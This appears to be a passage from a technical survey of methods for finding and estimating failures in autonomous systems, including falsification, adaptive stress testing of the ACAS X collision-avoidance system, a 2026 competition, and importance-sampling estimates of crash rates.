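Bayesian optimisation also works poorly in many dimensions, because a few dozen tests leave almost all of a 40-dimensional space uncertain. BEACON therefore limits Bayesian optimisation to a small zone. It then takes the average and spread of the most damaging inputs, as CMA-ES does, and uses them to place the next zone. Yancosek and Baheri report that BEACON found a higher percentage of violations than Bayesian optimisation alone and needed significantly fewer simulations than CMA-ES. The zones can still converge on a local minimum, so BEACON checks whether each new zone has produced a lower score than the last.

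### When the system contains a neural network

If the car detects other vehicles with a neural network that processes camera images, a search over pixels would have millions of dimensions, and nobody can write a formula for which images contain a car. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia addressed both problems in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), where they tested an automatic emergency braking system. They kept the formal requirement for the whole vehicle, where distance and speed are easy to define, and used it to narrow down which images to examine.

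The method first replaces the network with a stand-in that is always right, and then with one that is always wrong. Testing these versions takes little computation because neither needs images. In the cut-in example with a 35 m gap, suppose a run lasts 20 seconds. A car that never detects the slower vehicle still keeps the required distance if the speed difference is below 1.65 m/s, because it doesn't have time to close the gap. A car with perfect detection violates the requirement if the difference is above 13.8 m/s, because it brakes too late. The network's answers can only affect whether the car violates the requirement between these two speeds, so the tester looks for detection errors there.

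The second search varies a few describable features of the scene, such as the other car's position and the brightness, and looks for images the network gets wrong. The tester then runs the complete system on those scenes, because an error in one image may do no harm if the network detects the car in the next. This division saves a lot of work, but it assumes that the worst case is a network that is always wrong. A network that errs only at certain moments could in principle cause a violation that doesn't appear with either stand-in.

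In 2019, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues released VerifAI, a toolkit that made the search over scene features more widely usable. The user defines the features, connects a simulator and supplies a requirement in temporal logic. VerifAI can choose tests at random or use the scores of earlier tests to choose new ones, with methods such as simulated annealing and Bayesian optimisation. It collects the failures in a table so that the user can look for shared features, and it can use the failures as new training data for the network.

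VerifAI can take its scenes from Scenic, a programming language that Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues also published in 2019. A Scenic program describes a family of scenes. It might place a parked car near the kerb at an angle of 10 to 20 degrees, with random colour and weather. The user can also add conditions, for example that the parked car must be visible from the test vehicle, and Scenic discards scenes that break them. This deals with part of the validity problem before any simulation runs, but only for the conditions the user has written down. Scenic's probabilities describe which scenes to generate, but a falsification search doesn't otherwise consider how likely its violations are. Adaptive stress testing, introduced in 2015, includes that likelihood in the score.

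### Cheap and expensive simulators

A tester may have both a detailed simulator that runs slowly and a rough one that runs quickly. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, used both in one search. Their model treats the detailed simulator's robustness as a multiple of the rough simulator's robustness plus a correction, and fits a Gaussian process to the correction:

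$$\rho_{\text{detailed}}(e) = \eta\,\rho_{\text{rough}}(e) + \rho_{\text{gap}}(e)$$

Here $e$ is the test input and $\eta$ is a constant that the method estimates from the data. For each possible test on each simulator, the method divides the information the run should give about the location of the worst score by the computation the run requires. It then runs the test with the highest ratio.

The 2022 study used three small control tasks, in which a trained controller balances a pole on a cart, drives a car up a hill or lands a spacecraft. Shahrooei and colleagues made the rough simulators by adding noise to the detailed ones or rounding their numbers, and assumed that a detailed run took five times as much computation as a rough one. The combined search needed 10% to 24% fewer detailed runs than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. If one rough run replaces each detailed run saved, a 20% reduction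 in detailed runs lowers total computation by 16%. On the landing task, ordinary Bayesian optimisation still found the worst violations on average, with a minimum robustness of −0.55 against −0.36 and −0.49 for the two combined searches.

A larger study, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024), kept the pole and landing tasks and added three driving tasks, set on a highway, at a merge and at a roundabout. It also compared searches that used two simulators with searches that used three. Based on measurements, a detailed run took between 2.6 and 27.2 times as much computation as the roughest one.

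Some violations found on a rough simulator do not occur on the detailed one, so the researchers checked each violation before counting it. The combined searches reduced the computation needed per confirmed violation by 32% to 50% on the pole task, 65% to 69% on landing, 18% to 26% on the highway and 61% to 70% on the roundabout. On the merge, one version reduced it by 58% and the other by only 2.7%. With three simulators on that task, half the runs used the one that required the most computation.

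These savings don't translate directly into hours, because Shahrooei and colleagues calculated them using the ratio of running times multiplied by a measure of how similar the simulators' results were. Some of the differences between simulators were also artificial. In the pole task, for example, the detailed version pushes the cart twice as hard, which changes the task itself. When every method had the same number of runs, Bayesian optimisation on the detailed simulator alone found more confirmed violations in four of the five tasks. The combined search is useful when detailed runs are slow, and the case for it would be stronger if it were tested on a simulator that takes minutes or hours to run.

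### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP compares falsification tools on shared models every year. The 2026 models included an automatic gearbox, an engine's fuel control, five cars following one another, a pacemaker, and two controllers that contain neural networks. Eight tools took part. The rules called for ten trials of each tool on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial, but some tools were not run on every requirement. Khandait independently checked the submitted inputs where the checking software allowed it. Khandait and colleagues declared no winner because no tool was clearly better than all the others.

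Four requirements show how much the results varied. Each entry gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in those trials.

| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Gearbox: slow engine implies speed below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 4 (982) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) |
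| Five cars: rule linking the gaps of two pairs | 10 (37) | 10 (33) | 10 (4.5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |
| Pacemaker: between 8 and 15 paced beats in 10 s | 6 (576) | 7 (784) | no result | 0 | 10 (5) |

Random testing succeeded in all ten trials for 13 of 16 requirements on the gearbox and five-car models, so these benchmarks often can't show that a clever search was necessary. ARIsTEO, which searches a simple surrogate and checks promising inputs on the real model, did worse than random testing on the second gearbox requirement. Its developers designed it for models that take hours to simulate, where saving even a few runs matters.

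CRLFal was a new entrant in 2026. It trains a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, to choose the input step by step. It rewards the agent during the run for behaviour that contributes to a violation, which gives the search more information than a single score at the end. CRLFal was limited to only 100 simulations per trial, but its team submitted results for only some of the models.

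GLLMPro, also new, prompts the language model GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time, giving it the requirement, the input names and any earlier scores. In every trial, its first simulation violated the first gearbox requirement. GLLMPro had no earlier scores to use at that point, so this isn't a search result in the usual sense. The inputs were named "throttle" and "brake", so the model could have guessed that full throttle would make the car go fast. It may also have seen these public benchmarks in training. On the five-car rule in the table, where such guesses help less, GLLMPro did worse than random testing.

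Some of the competition's results also show that a search that finds no violation is only weak evidence that none exists. On another five-car requirement, random search found no violation in ten trials totaling 15,000 simulations, while CRLFal and ForeSee each found one in eight of ten trials. No tool found a violation of the requirement for a steam condenser with a neural-network controller. The condenser may meet the requirement for all permitted inputs, or every tool may have missed a violation.

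Part-X, a Bayesian method in the Python version of S-TaLiRo, also estimates what fraction of the input space violates the requirement, with 95% confidence bounds. It divides the space into regions and fits a Gaussian process in each. The bounds need caution, because for one gearbox requirement both were zero even though Part-X found violations in all ten trials. Random testing needed 74 simulations on average to violate the same requirement, which suggests that somewhat more than 1% of inputs violate it.

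A search that finds no violation can still produce a model of the system that engineers can reuse for other requirements. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, pointed out that most falsification tools discard their results and start again for each new requirement. His tool, FalCAuN, uses its simulations to learn a simplified finite-state model of the system. It checks this model exhaustively against the requirement and tests any violation on the real system. If the real system behaves differently, FalCAuN corrects the model and checks again. When it finds no violation, it reports that the requirement holds, but this is correct only if the learned model matches the real system, which testing alone usually can't establish.

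## Searching for the most likely failure, from 2015

A falsification search looks for the lowest score it can reach, however unlikely the scenario. In driving tests, this can make the result nearly worthless. An oncoming car can always swerve into the test car's lane too late for any controller to avoid a collision, and finding that crash shows only that such crashes are possible, which was already known. The crash is a poor test because it is so rare, but a validity check wouldn't exclude it, since drivers do occasionally swerve like that.

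Adaptive stress testing therefore searches for the most probable failure, an aim that Corso and colleagues call most-likely failure analysis. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method requires a simulator and a model of how probable each disturbance is. A disturbance is anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or another driver's decision to brake.

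### Turning the search into a decision problem

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step the agent sees the current state and takes an action. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. When engineers train a self-driving car this way, the car is the agent. Here the tester is the agent, and the car is part of the world. The state is everything in the simulator, and each action is a disturbance $x$. The tester wants the sequence of disturbances that solves

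$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the run ends in a failure}$$

where $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$. The reward has three cases:

$$R = \begin{cases} \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at each step before the end} \\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \end{cases}$$

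$R_E$ is a fixed bonus, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to failing. The reward uses logarithms because the agent maximises the sum of its rewards, whereas the probabilities of successive disturbances multiply. The path with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product.

Suppose that in each second another driver continues steadily with probability 0.9, changes lane with probability 0.05, brakes with probability 0.049 or swerves violently with probability 0.001. The bonus $R_E$ is 100. Two invented three-second paths end in a collision, and a third, included for comparison, is uneventful.

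| What the other driver does | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, steady, swerves | 0.0008 | −7.1 | collision | 92.9 |
| Changes lane, brakes, steady | 0.0022 | −6.1 | collision | 93.9 |
| Steady, steady, steady | 0.73 | −0.3 | misses by 3 m | −3.3 |

The lane change followed by braking gets the highest reward. It requires two unusual actions and the swerve requires only one, but it is still 2.7 times as likely as the swerve. It is probably also more useful to a developer, because a better controller could have left more room after the lane change.

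The bonus, $R_E$, has to be large. If it were zero, the two collisions would score −7.1 and −6.1, and the search would settle on the uneventful run, which scores −3.3. The miss distance helps mainly until the search finds its first failure. After that, the search looks for a more probable one. The reward does not account for whether a collision is a scrape or a fatal crash.

### Monte Carlo tree search

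With four possible actions per step, a run of 50 steps has about $10^{30}$ possible paths. Lee and colleagues explore them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that also became known for playing Go. The root of the tree is the starting situation, each branch is a disturbance, and each node is the situation that a sequence of disturbances leads to. For every branch, the tree stores how often the search has tried it and the average total reward that followed. One iteration works like this:

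1. Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the branch with the highest value of $Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,x)}$. Here $Q$ is the branch's average reward, $N(s)$ counts visits to the node, $N(s,x)$ counts tries of the branch, and $c$ sets how much the search explores.
2. When it reaches a situation that isn't in the tree, it adds a node there.
3. It completes the run with disturbances drawn at random from the probability model. This part is called a rollout.
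4. It adds up the rewards and updates the averages along the branches it followed.

The square root is larger for branches that the search has seldom tried. Suppose the search has visited a node ten times. One branch has an average of −20 after eight tries, and another has −60 after two. With $c = 100$, the value Lee and colleagues used, the first branch scores 34 and the second 47, so the search tries the second branch again despite its lower average.

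This procedure fails when disturbances are continuous quantities such as a turn rate, because the search could try a new value on every visit and gather little information about any one value. Progressive widening limits the number of branches at a node to about $kN(s)^\alpha$. With the study's settings of $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a node has 4 branches after 10 visits, about 25 after 100 and about 177 after 1,000. The average number of tries per branch therefore rises slowly, from 2.5 to 4 to 5.6.

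The search often finds the best path during a rollout, which the tree doesn't record, so Lee and colleagues save the best complete path separately. The search approaches the true optimum as the number of iterations grows without limit, so after a few thousand iterations, "the most likely failure" means the most likely one found so far.

### Controlling only the random seeds

Tree search has to return to earlier situations, but testers can't read or restore the state of many simulators. Lee and colleagues received the aircraft system as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. Their solution relies on simulated randomness coming from a pseudorandom number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting integer, or seed.

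In this version, the tester's action at each step is a seed. The simulator uses the seed to draw a disturbance, moves forward one step, and returns the disturbance's probability, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance. To return to an earlier situation, the tester restarts the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. The list of seeds takes the place of the hidden state in the tree, and developers can also use it to replay a failure exactly.

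Seeds have no meaningful order, though. Seed 5,001 may produce a sharp left turn and seed 5,002 a gentle climb, so the tester can't take a promising turn and make it slightly sharper. The search can only draw more seeds and keep the ones that work well, which is one reason it needs progressive widening.

### Near mid-air collisions in ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large aircraft in many countries must carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, roughly 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, instruct the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, looking for near mid-air collisions, where two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

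The search controlled the pilots' turns and airspeed at all times, and the rest of their flying when they had no instruction from the system. The probabilities came from a statistical model of pilots' manoeuvres based on radar data from the whole national airspace. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction perfectly, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones.

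Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft, using 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near mid-air collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft heading towards the same point, they found one from 25 of 100 starts, using 1,000 iterations each. These proportions are not failure rates, because the search was adaptive and the researchers had picked starting positions likely to bring the aircraft together. From the other 82 two-aircraft starts, a near mid-air collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

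The researchers also compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every manoeuvre at random from the same model. They gave both methods equal computing time, since maintaining the tree takes time too. Tree search found more near mid-air collisions as the time limit increased, while plain Monte Carlo found none at any limit. This is good evidence that undirected sampling was ineffective here. It is weaker evidence that the tree itself helped, because tree search also used the miss distance and plain Monte Carlo did not. An optimiser that minimised the miss distance would have been harder to beat.

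Many of the two-aircraft cases depended on timing. In one, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft from below, and a reversed instruction came too late. In other cases a pilot flew against the instruction before obeying it, or one aircraft turned unusually fast. Some resembled the swerving car, with two aircraft about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other. So including probability in the reward did not exclude such cases. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model implies, because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic well before its first instruction, and the simulator omitted those warnings.

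The likelihoods given for these paths are probability densities, not probabilities. The late climb, for example, had a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. The size of a density depends on the units of measurement and the number of steps, so these values are useful mainly for ranking similar paths.

The three-aircraft search exposed a weakness in the system's design. Aircraft coordinate in pairs, exchanging messages to decide which one climbs and which descends. A third aircraft can make these messages conflict. Usually only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it. In these cases all three received them, so ACAS X told all three to keep the same vertical speed, and they converged without separating in height. Lee and colleagues described this to the ACAS X team and learned that it was a known issue, which the developers of both systems were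 addressing. The search had found the fault without any information about how the coordination worked.

The developers could have ACAS X intervene earlier to handle sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary instructions in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues argued that the decision had to take into account how rare such cases were. They report that their results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

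### Failures in one system but not in another

A developer who replaces an old system needs to know where the new one is worse. Differential adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one containing the system under test (1) and the other a baseline (2). When both runs have ended, the terminal rewards add up to

$$R_E\,[\text{1 fails}] - d_1\,[\text{1 is safe}] - R_E\,[\text{2 fails}] + d_2\,[\text{2 is safe}]$$

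where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The logarithms of both paths' probabilities are added as before. If both systems fail, the two bonuses cancel, so the search gains most from scenarios where only the system under test fails. The same method can compare a new version of a program with the previous one.

Lee and colleagues ran this search from 2,700 two-aircraft starts and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained a near mid-air collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and they came from only 10 of the starts. With the roles reversed, 39 paths from 22 starts contained a near mid-air collision under TCAS but not under ACAS X. The result agrees with earlier Monte Carlo studies that found ACAS X safer, but the counts are small, and paths from the same start are often near-copies.

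The individual cases were more informative than the totals. ACAS X waits longer than TCAS before giving instructions, which avoids many needless ones. This delay was harmful in several of the 28 cases, where an aircraft was climbing or descending very fast and TCAS had resolved the conflict by acting earlier. TCAS sometimes reversed an instruction just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and the pilots' delayed responses then brought the aircraft back toward each other.

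### Cars, ships and language-model planners

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars and replaced tree search with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network learns which disturbance to choose in each state, so it can apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. It found failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and it did so more efficiently. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) applied the method to image-based controllers, using changes to the input image as the disturbances. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. Adaptive stress testing found more failures, and more probable ones, than plain Monte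 Carlo did.

In collision-avoidance tests for ships, the results depended heavily on which disturbances the tester could choose. Early tests let the tester control another ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) report in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* that this could produce jerky, unrealistic paths in which the other ship kept steering at the ship under test. A later version let the tester choose only waypoints, and only when the other ship reached the previous one. The paths became more realistic, but the search found only near-collisions.

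Sitorus and colleagues responded by giving the tester two ships to control. The tester can give each ship up to five new waypoints, with a course change of at most 30 degrees at each one. The reward at first favours courses that would intercept the ship under test, then gradually puts more weight on smooth steering. The tester is a neural network with a memory of earlier observations, because it cannot observe the simulator's full state. They report that the trained network works across different encounters and against a version of the collision-avoidance system it did not train on. If that holds more widely, a developer could reuse one trained tester for each new release and skip most of the search.

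Language models are now tested as well. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of models that drive a simulated car. The model reads a description of the traffic and picks one of five actions, such as accelerating or merging left. The tester freezes the scene and uses tree search to choose changes to the description, such as removing the other cars' speeds, adding sensor noise or shuffling the details. The permitted changes give 240 versions of each prompt. The model answers each version five times, and the score measures how much the answers disagree or, in another variant, how badly the chosen actions turn out.

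Across 20 scenes, three small open models gave more than two different actions in about 45% of all 240 prompt versions. Searches limited to about 60 versions found nearly the same share, 43% to 47%. Chakraborty and colleagues take this as evidence that the smaller searches are efficient. But a random sample of 60 versions would also have a share of about 45%, so the figures don't show that tree search steered towards the prompts that made the models uncertain.

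The reward in this study also omits probability, so every lost sensor counts the same however likely it is to fail. The search looks for the most disruptive changes rather than the most likely ones, although Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could add a penalty for improbable sensor failures. *ASTPrompter* (2025), by Hardy and colleagues, stayed closer to the original aim by training a language model to write probable-sounding prompts that draw toxic replies. The method needs the tested model's token probabilities, which many commercial providers don't reveal.

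### Repeated and unavoidable failures

Searching for a single best path does not reward variety. Once the search has found a collision, it improves its result most by making small changes that raise the probability, so its ten best paths may all be versions of one crash. In practice it also tends to return collisions that the car could not have avoided, if the probability model makes them likely enough. Starting from many different situations, as in the ACAS X study, reduces repetition, but each search can still converge on the same kind of failure.

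Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) addressed both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They added a reward for failures in which the car under test behaved improperly, according to a published set of rules on safe distances and responses. They also rewarded paths that differed from failures already found. The modified search found a larger and more varied set of failures than the original.

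These additions change which failures the search favors. The reward measures probability on a logarithmic scale, so a bonus of 3 for an improper response can lead the search to choose a failure up to $e^3$, or about 20, times less likely than one without the bonus. The rules also become part of the oracle, so the modified search gives less weight to a collision in which the car obeyed all of them but hit someone a more careful driver would have avoided.

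### Failures that are hard to reach

Rewarding probability can also prevent a search from finding any failure. Without a useful miss distance, every safe run receives the same final penalty, so the rewards for safe runs differ only by how probable the disturbances were. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that the tester may then learn to take only likely actions. In the earlier example, the other driver would continue steadily on every run.

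Their remedy is an algorithm called go-explore, which records the situations it has reached and explores further from the promising ones. They tested it on a car approaching a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Go-explore found collisions without using the distance between the car and the pedestrian, in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

Slow simulators are another problem, because reinforcement learning may need a very large number of runs. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) first finds a failure on a fast, rough simulator and then uses the backward algorithm to transfer it to a detailed one. Training on the detailed simulator begins just before the end of the known failure, where the tester has only a few disturbances left to choose. Once the tester can produce a collision from there, training moves to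 a slightly earlier starting point, and so on back to the beginning. In driving case studies, this method needed far fewer detailed simulation steps than a direct search. However, it can't find a failure that has no counterpart on the rough simulator, because every search starts from a failure found there.

### The assumed probabilities

A search for the most likely failure can be no more accurate than its probability model. In the three-second example, suppose that drivers swerve with probability 0.003 instead of 0.001 and continue steadily with probability 0.898. The failure with the swerve then has a probability of 0.0024 and the one with the lane change followed by braking has a probability of 0.0022, so the search returns the swerve, where the crash is unavoidable. Few testers could tell from data which of the two models is right.

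The search also cannot find failures that depend on anything the model rules out. In the ACAS X study, the simulated pilots never ignored an instruction or took eight seconds to respond, and the sensors had no noise. That study's model of ordinary manoeuvres came from a large body of radar data, whereas Sitorus and colleagues assume a bell-shaped distribution for changes in a ship's course. This assumption gives smooth paths high scores, but it doesn't establish how often real captains steer that way.

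A tester can repeat the search with several plausible models and check whether it finds the same failures. When no credible model exists, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) substitutes a classifier that learns from experts which traffic situations are critical and guides the search towards them. The search then finds failures that pass through situations experts consider dangerous, though these failures may not be common.

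Even with a perfect model, the most likely failure can account for only a tiny part of the risk. If one path to a collision has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others have a probability of one in 100 million each, the others together are 100 times as likely. Estimating the total probability of failure requires different methods.

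## Estimating failure rates from adaptively chosen tests, from 2016

Anyone deciding whether to deploy a system needs to know how often it will fail in use. In random testing, a tester draws $n$ tests independently from the operating distribution (how often each situation occurs in real use) and estimates the failure rate as the share that fail. If none fail, the tester can still state an upper bound. A system with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails in less than 0.1% of use.

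Neither calculation works for an adaptive search. The share of failures is usually far too high because the tester was looking for failures. The $3/n$ bound assumes independent tests drawn from the operating distribution, and an adaptive search breaks both assumptions. A tester who spends 3,000 runs on small changes to one near miss learns almost nothing about other situations. If the runs covered the worst situations anyone could think of, 3,000 passes are probably better evidence than 3,000 passes on random tests, but the bound can't be used to calculate how much better.

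### Importance sampling

A tester can choose dangerous tests and still estimate the failure rate by correcting for how often each test would have come up in real use. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and Zhao, Lam and colleagues applied it to automated cars in lane-change scenarios in 2016. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of test $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ the probability with which the tester generates it. With $f(x) = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate from $n$ tests is

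$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, occurs in 0.1% of use, and the tester includes it in half of 1,000 tests. The system fails in 20% of hazard cases and never otherwise, so 100 tests fail and the raw failure rate is 10%. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The weighted estimate is $100 \times 0.002 / 1{,}000$, or 0.02%, which is the true rate (20% of 0.1%).

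The standard error of this estimate is about 0.002 percentage points. Random testing would need roughly 555,000 tests to be as precise, because only one test in 5,000 would fail.

In theory, the tester could do better by generating only failures, each in proportion to its probability in real use. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single test would be enough to estimate it. But before testing, the tester would need to know where all the failures are and their total probability. Adaptive methods approach this ideal in stages, using each batch of results to choose a better $q$ for the next batch.

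### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method restricts $q$ to a simple family, such as normal distributions, and repeatedly adjusts its parameters. However, the first batch is drawn from something close to ordinary use, so it may contain no failures to learn from. Corso and colleagues describe a common solution in which the method treats the worst few tests as failures and makes the criterion for failure stricter each round.

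The controller from the cut-in example collides at a gap of 35 m whenever the speed difference exceeds about 14.4 m/s. Suppose that in ordinary traffic the difference is normally distributed with a mean of 5 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. About 1.4 cut-ins per million then end in a collision. The tester keeps the standard deviation at 2 and adjusts only the mean:

1. Draw 1,000 tests from the current distribution and run them.
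2. Find the threshold that separates the worst 10% from the rest.
3. Weight each of those worst tests by $p/q$ and take their weighted average as the new mean.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the collision boundary, then estimate the failure rate with the importance-sampling formula.

Leaving aside random variation, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | Mean speed difference | Threshold for the worst 10% | Next mean |
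|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 m/s | 7.6 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| 2 | 8.5 m/s | 11.1 m/s | 11.6 m/s |
| 3 | 11.6 m/s | 14.2 m/s | 14.6 m/s |
| 4 | 14.6 m/s | past the collision boundary | none needed |

About 55% of the tests in the fourth round end in a collision, and their weights give an estimate with a standard error of about 7% of the true rate. The tester has used 4,000 runs, whereas random testing would need more than 130 million for the same precision. Without the weights in step 3, the second round would move the mean to 12.0 instead of 11.6, because the tester would be treating extreme speeds as more common than they are.

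Researchers have used the method to estimate failure probabilities for aircraft collision-avoidance systems and autonomous vehicles. It works well in this example partly because a single normal distribution fits the collisions closely. If collisions occurred under two very different conditions, the fitted distribution might cover only one of them, or it might spread across both and place most tests in the safe conditions between them.

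### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a formula for $q$. It expresses a rare failure as a chain of more common events and multiplies their probabilities. In the adaptive version, the results themselves determine how many links the chain has:

1. Draw 1,000 tests from ordinary traffic, run them and sort them by score.
2. Keep the worst 100 and discard the rest. The score of the mildest test that remains becomes the threshold.
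3. Copy the surviving tests until there are 1,000 again.
4. Change each copy slightly, several times over. Reject any change that takes a test back to the safe side of the threshold, and accept the others at rates that preserve the proportions of ordinary traffic.
5. Return to sorting, and stop when the next threshold would pass the failure boundary. Then count the share of tests that fail.

In the cut-in example, the thresholds are about 7.6, 9.7, 11.2, 12.4 and 13.5 m/s. One test in ten passes each threshold, and about 14% of the final group collide, so the estimated collision rate is $0.1^5 \times 0.14$, or 1.4 per million.

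Without the changes in step 4, the copies would be 1,000 tests with only 100 different results. Simulating these changes takes most of the computation. With ten changes per copy, the example takes about 51,000 runs, and the standard error is at best about 23% of the true rate. The cross-entropy method did much better with 4,000 runs. Splitting is more useful when a test has many dimensions and nobody knows what shape the failure region has. Corso and colleagues report that it scales better to such problems, and that researchers have applied it to driving policies with many parameters.

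### When the sampler misses a failure region

Importance sampling is correct on average only if the tester has some chance of generating every failure that can occur in real use. Suppose the system in the hazard example also fails whenever a wet road reflects a low sun into its camera, and that this happens in 0.05% of use. The true failure rate is then 0.07%. If the generator can't produce a wet road with a low sun, the estimate stays at 0.02%. More tests reduce the standard error, which makes the tester more confident in the wrong estimate.

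A generator that rarely produces the second hazard is almost as misleading. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 tests came from ordinary use outside the first hazard. There is a 78% chance that none of them contains the low sun, in which case the tester again reports 0.02%. If one of them contains it, that failure has a weight of about 2, a thousand times the weight of each other failure, and the estimate jumps to 0.22%. The average over many repetitions of the study would be right, but the tester runs it only once and usually gets an answer that is much too low, with nothing in the results to suggest a problem.

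Lipkis and Agogino (2023) dealt with this problem when they combined importance sampling with adaptive stress testing in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*. Their example is an autonomous aircraft landing in gusty wind. They take a sequence of gusts that caused a failure and generate new sequences around it. At each time step they use an ordinary gust with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise add the gust from the known failure. This gives every sequence of gusts some chance of occurring and limits the weight of each step to $1/\varepsilon$. The weights of the steps multiply, however, so the weight of a whole landing can still be very large. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, twenty steps could in principle produce a weight of about a million.

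When adaptive stress testing has found several failures, Lipkis and Agogino pick one at random for each run and use it throughout. Mixing failures within a run could cancel them out, since a gust from the left and an equal gust from the right average to no wind. They still expect the method to underestimate the failure rate if it concentrates too much on one failure mode. They suggest also running plain random tests, which give a separate upper bound on the failure rate even if none of them fail.

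### Dense reinforcement learning

Ordinary driving tests would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to establish that a car is as safe as a human driver. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) used importance sampling to reduce this distance. The car under test drives among simulated vehicles that nearly always follow a statistical model of real traffic. At selected moments, the vehicle that poses the greatest danger makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. A formula that estimates the risk of a crash within the next second selects the vehicle and the move, and a separate neural network learns how probable that move should be in each situation.

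The reward for training the network follows from the aim of making the estimate as precise as possible:

$$r(x) = -\,[\text{crash}]\;\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\frac{p(x)}{b(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a whole drive, the bracket is 1 if the drive ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the test distribution the network is learning, and $b$ is the distribution of the training data. A crash with a large weight makes the estimate imprecise, so training penalizes the network for it, and the network learns to generate such crashes more often, which lowers their weight.

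Training on this reward is difficult because almost every drive ends safely and returns zero. The "dense" part of the method removes the time steps when nothing the other vehicles do affects the chance of a crash. It then joins the remaining steps together, so the network learns only from decisions that could have affected the outcome. In a simpler task, where the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of time steps. The dense version learned that task, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on it.

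Feng and colleagues also found that the network must not collect its own training data. If $b$ is the same as $q$, the network can avoid penalties by never producing crashes that are hard to evaluate, and the missing crashes can't be detected from its data. When they tried this, the estimate of the real crash rate was too low, even though the crash rate during training rose, which looked like progress. They therefore used a fixed $b$ that makes a hostile move 1% of the time and otherwise follows ordinary traffic.

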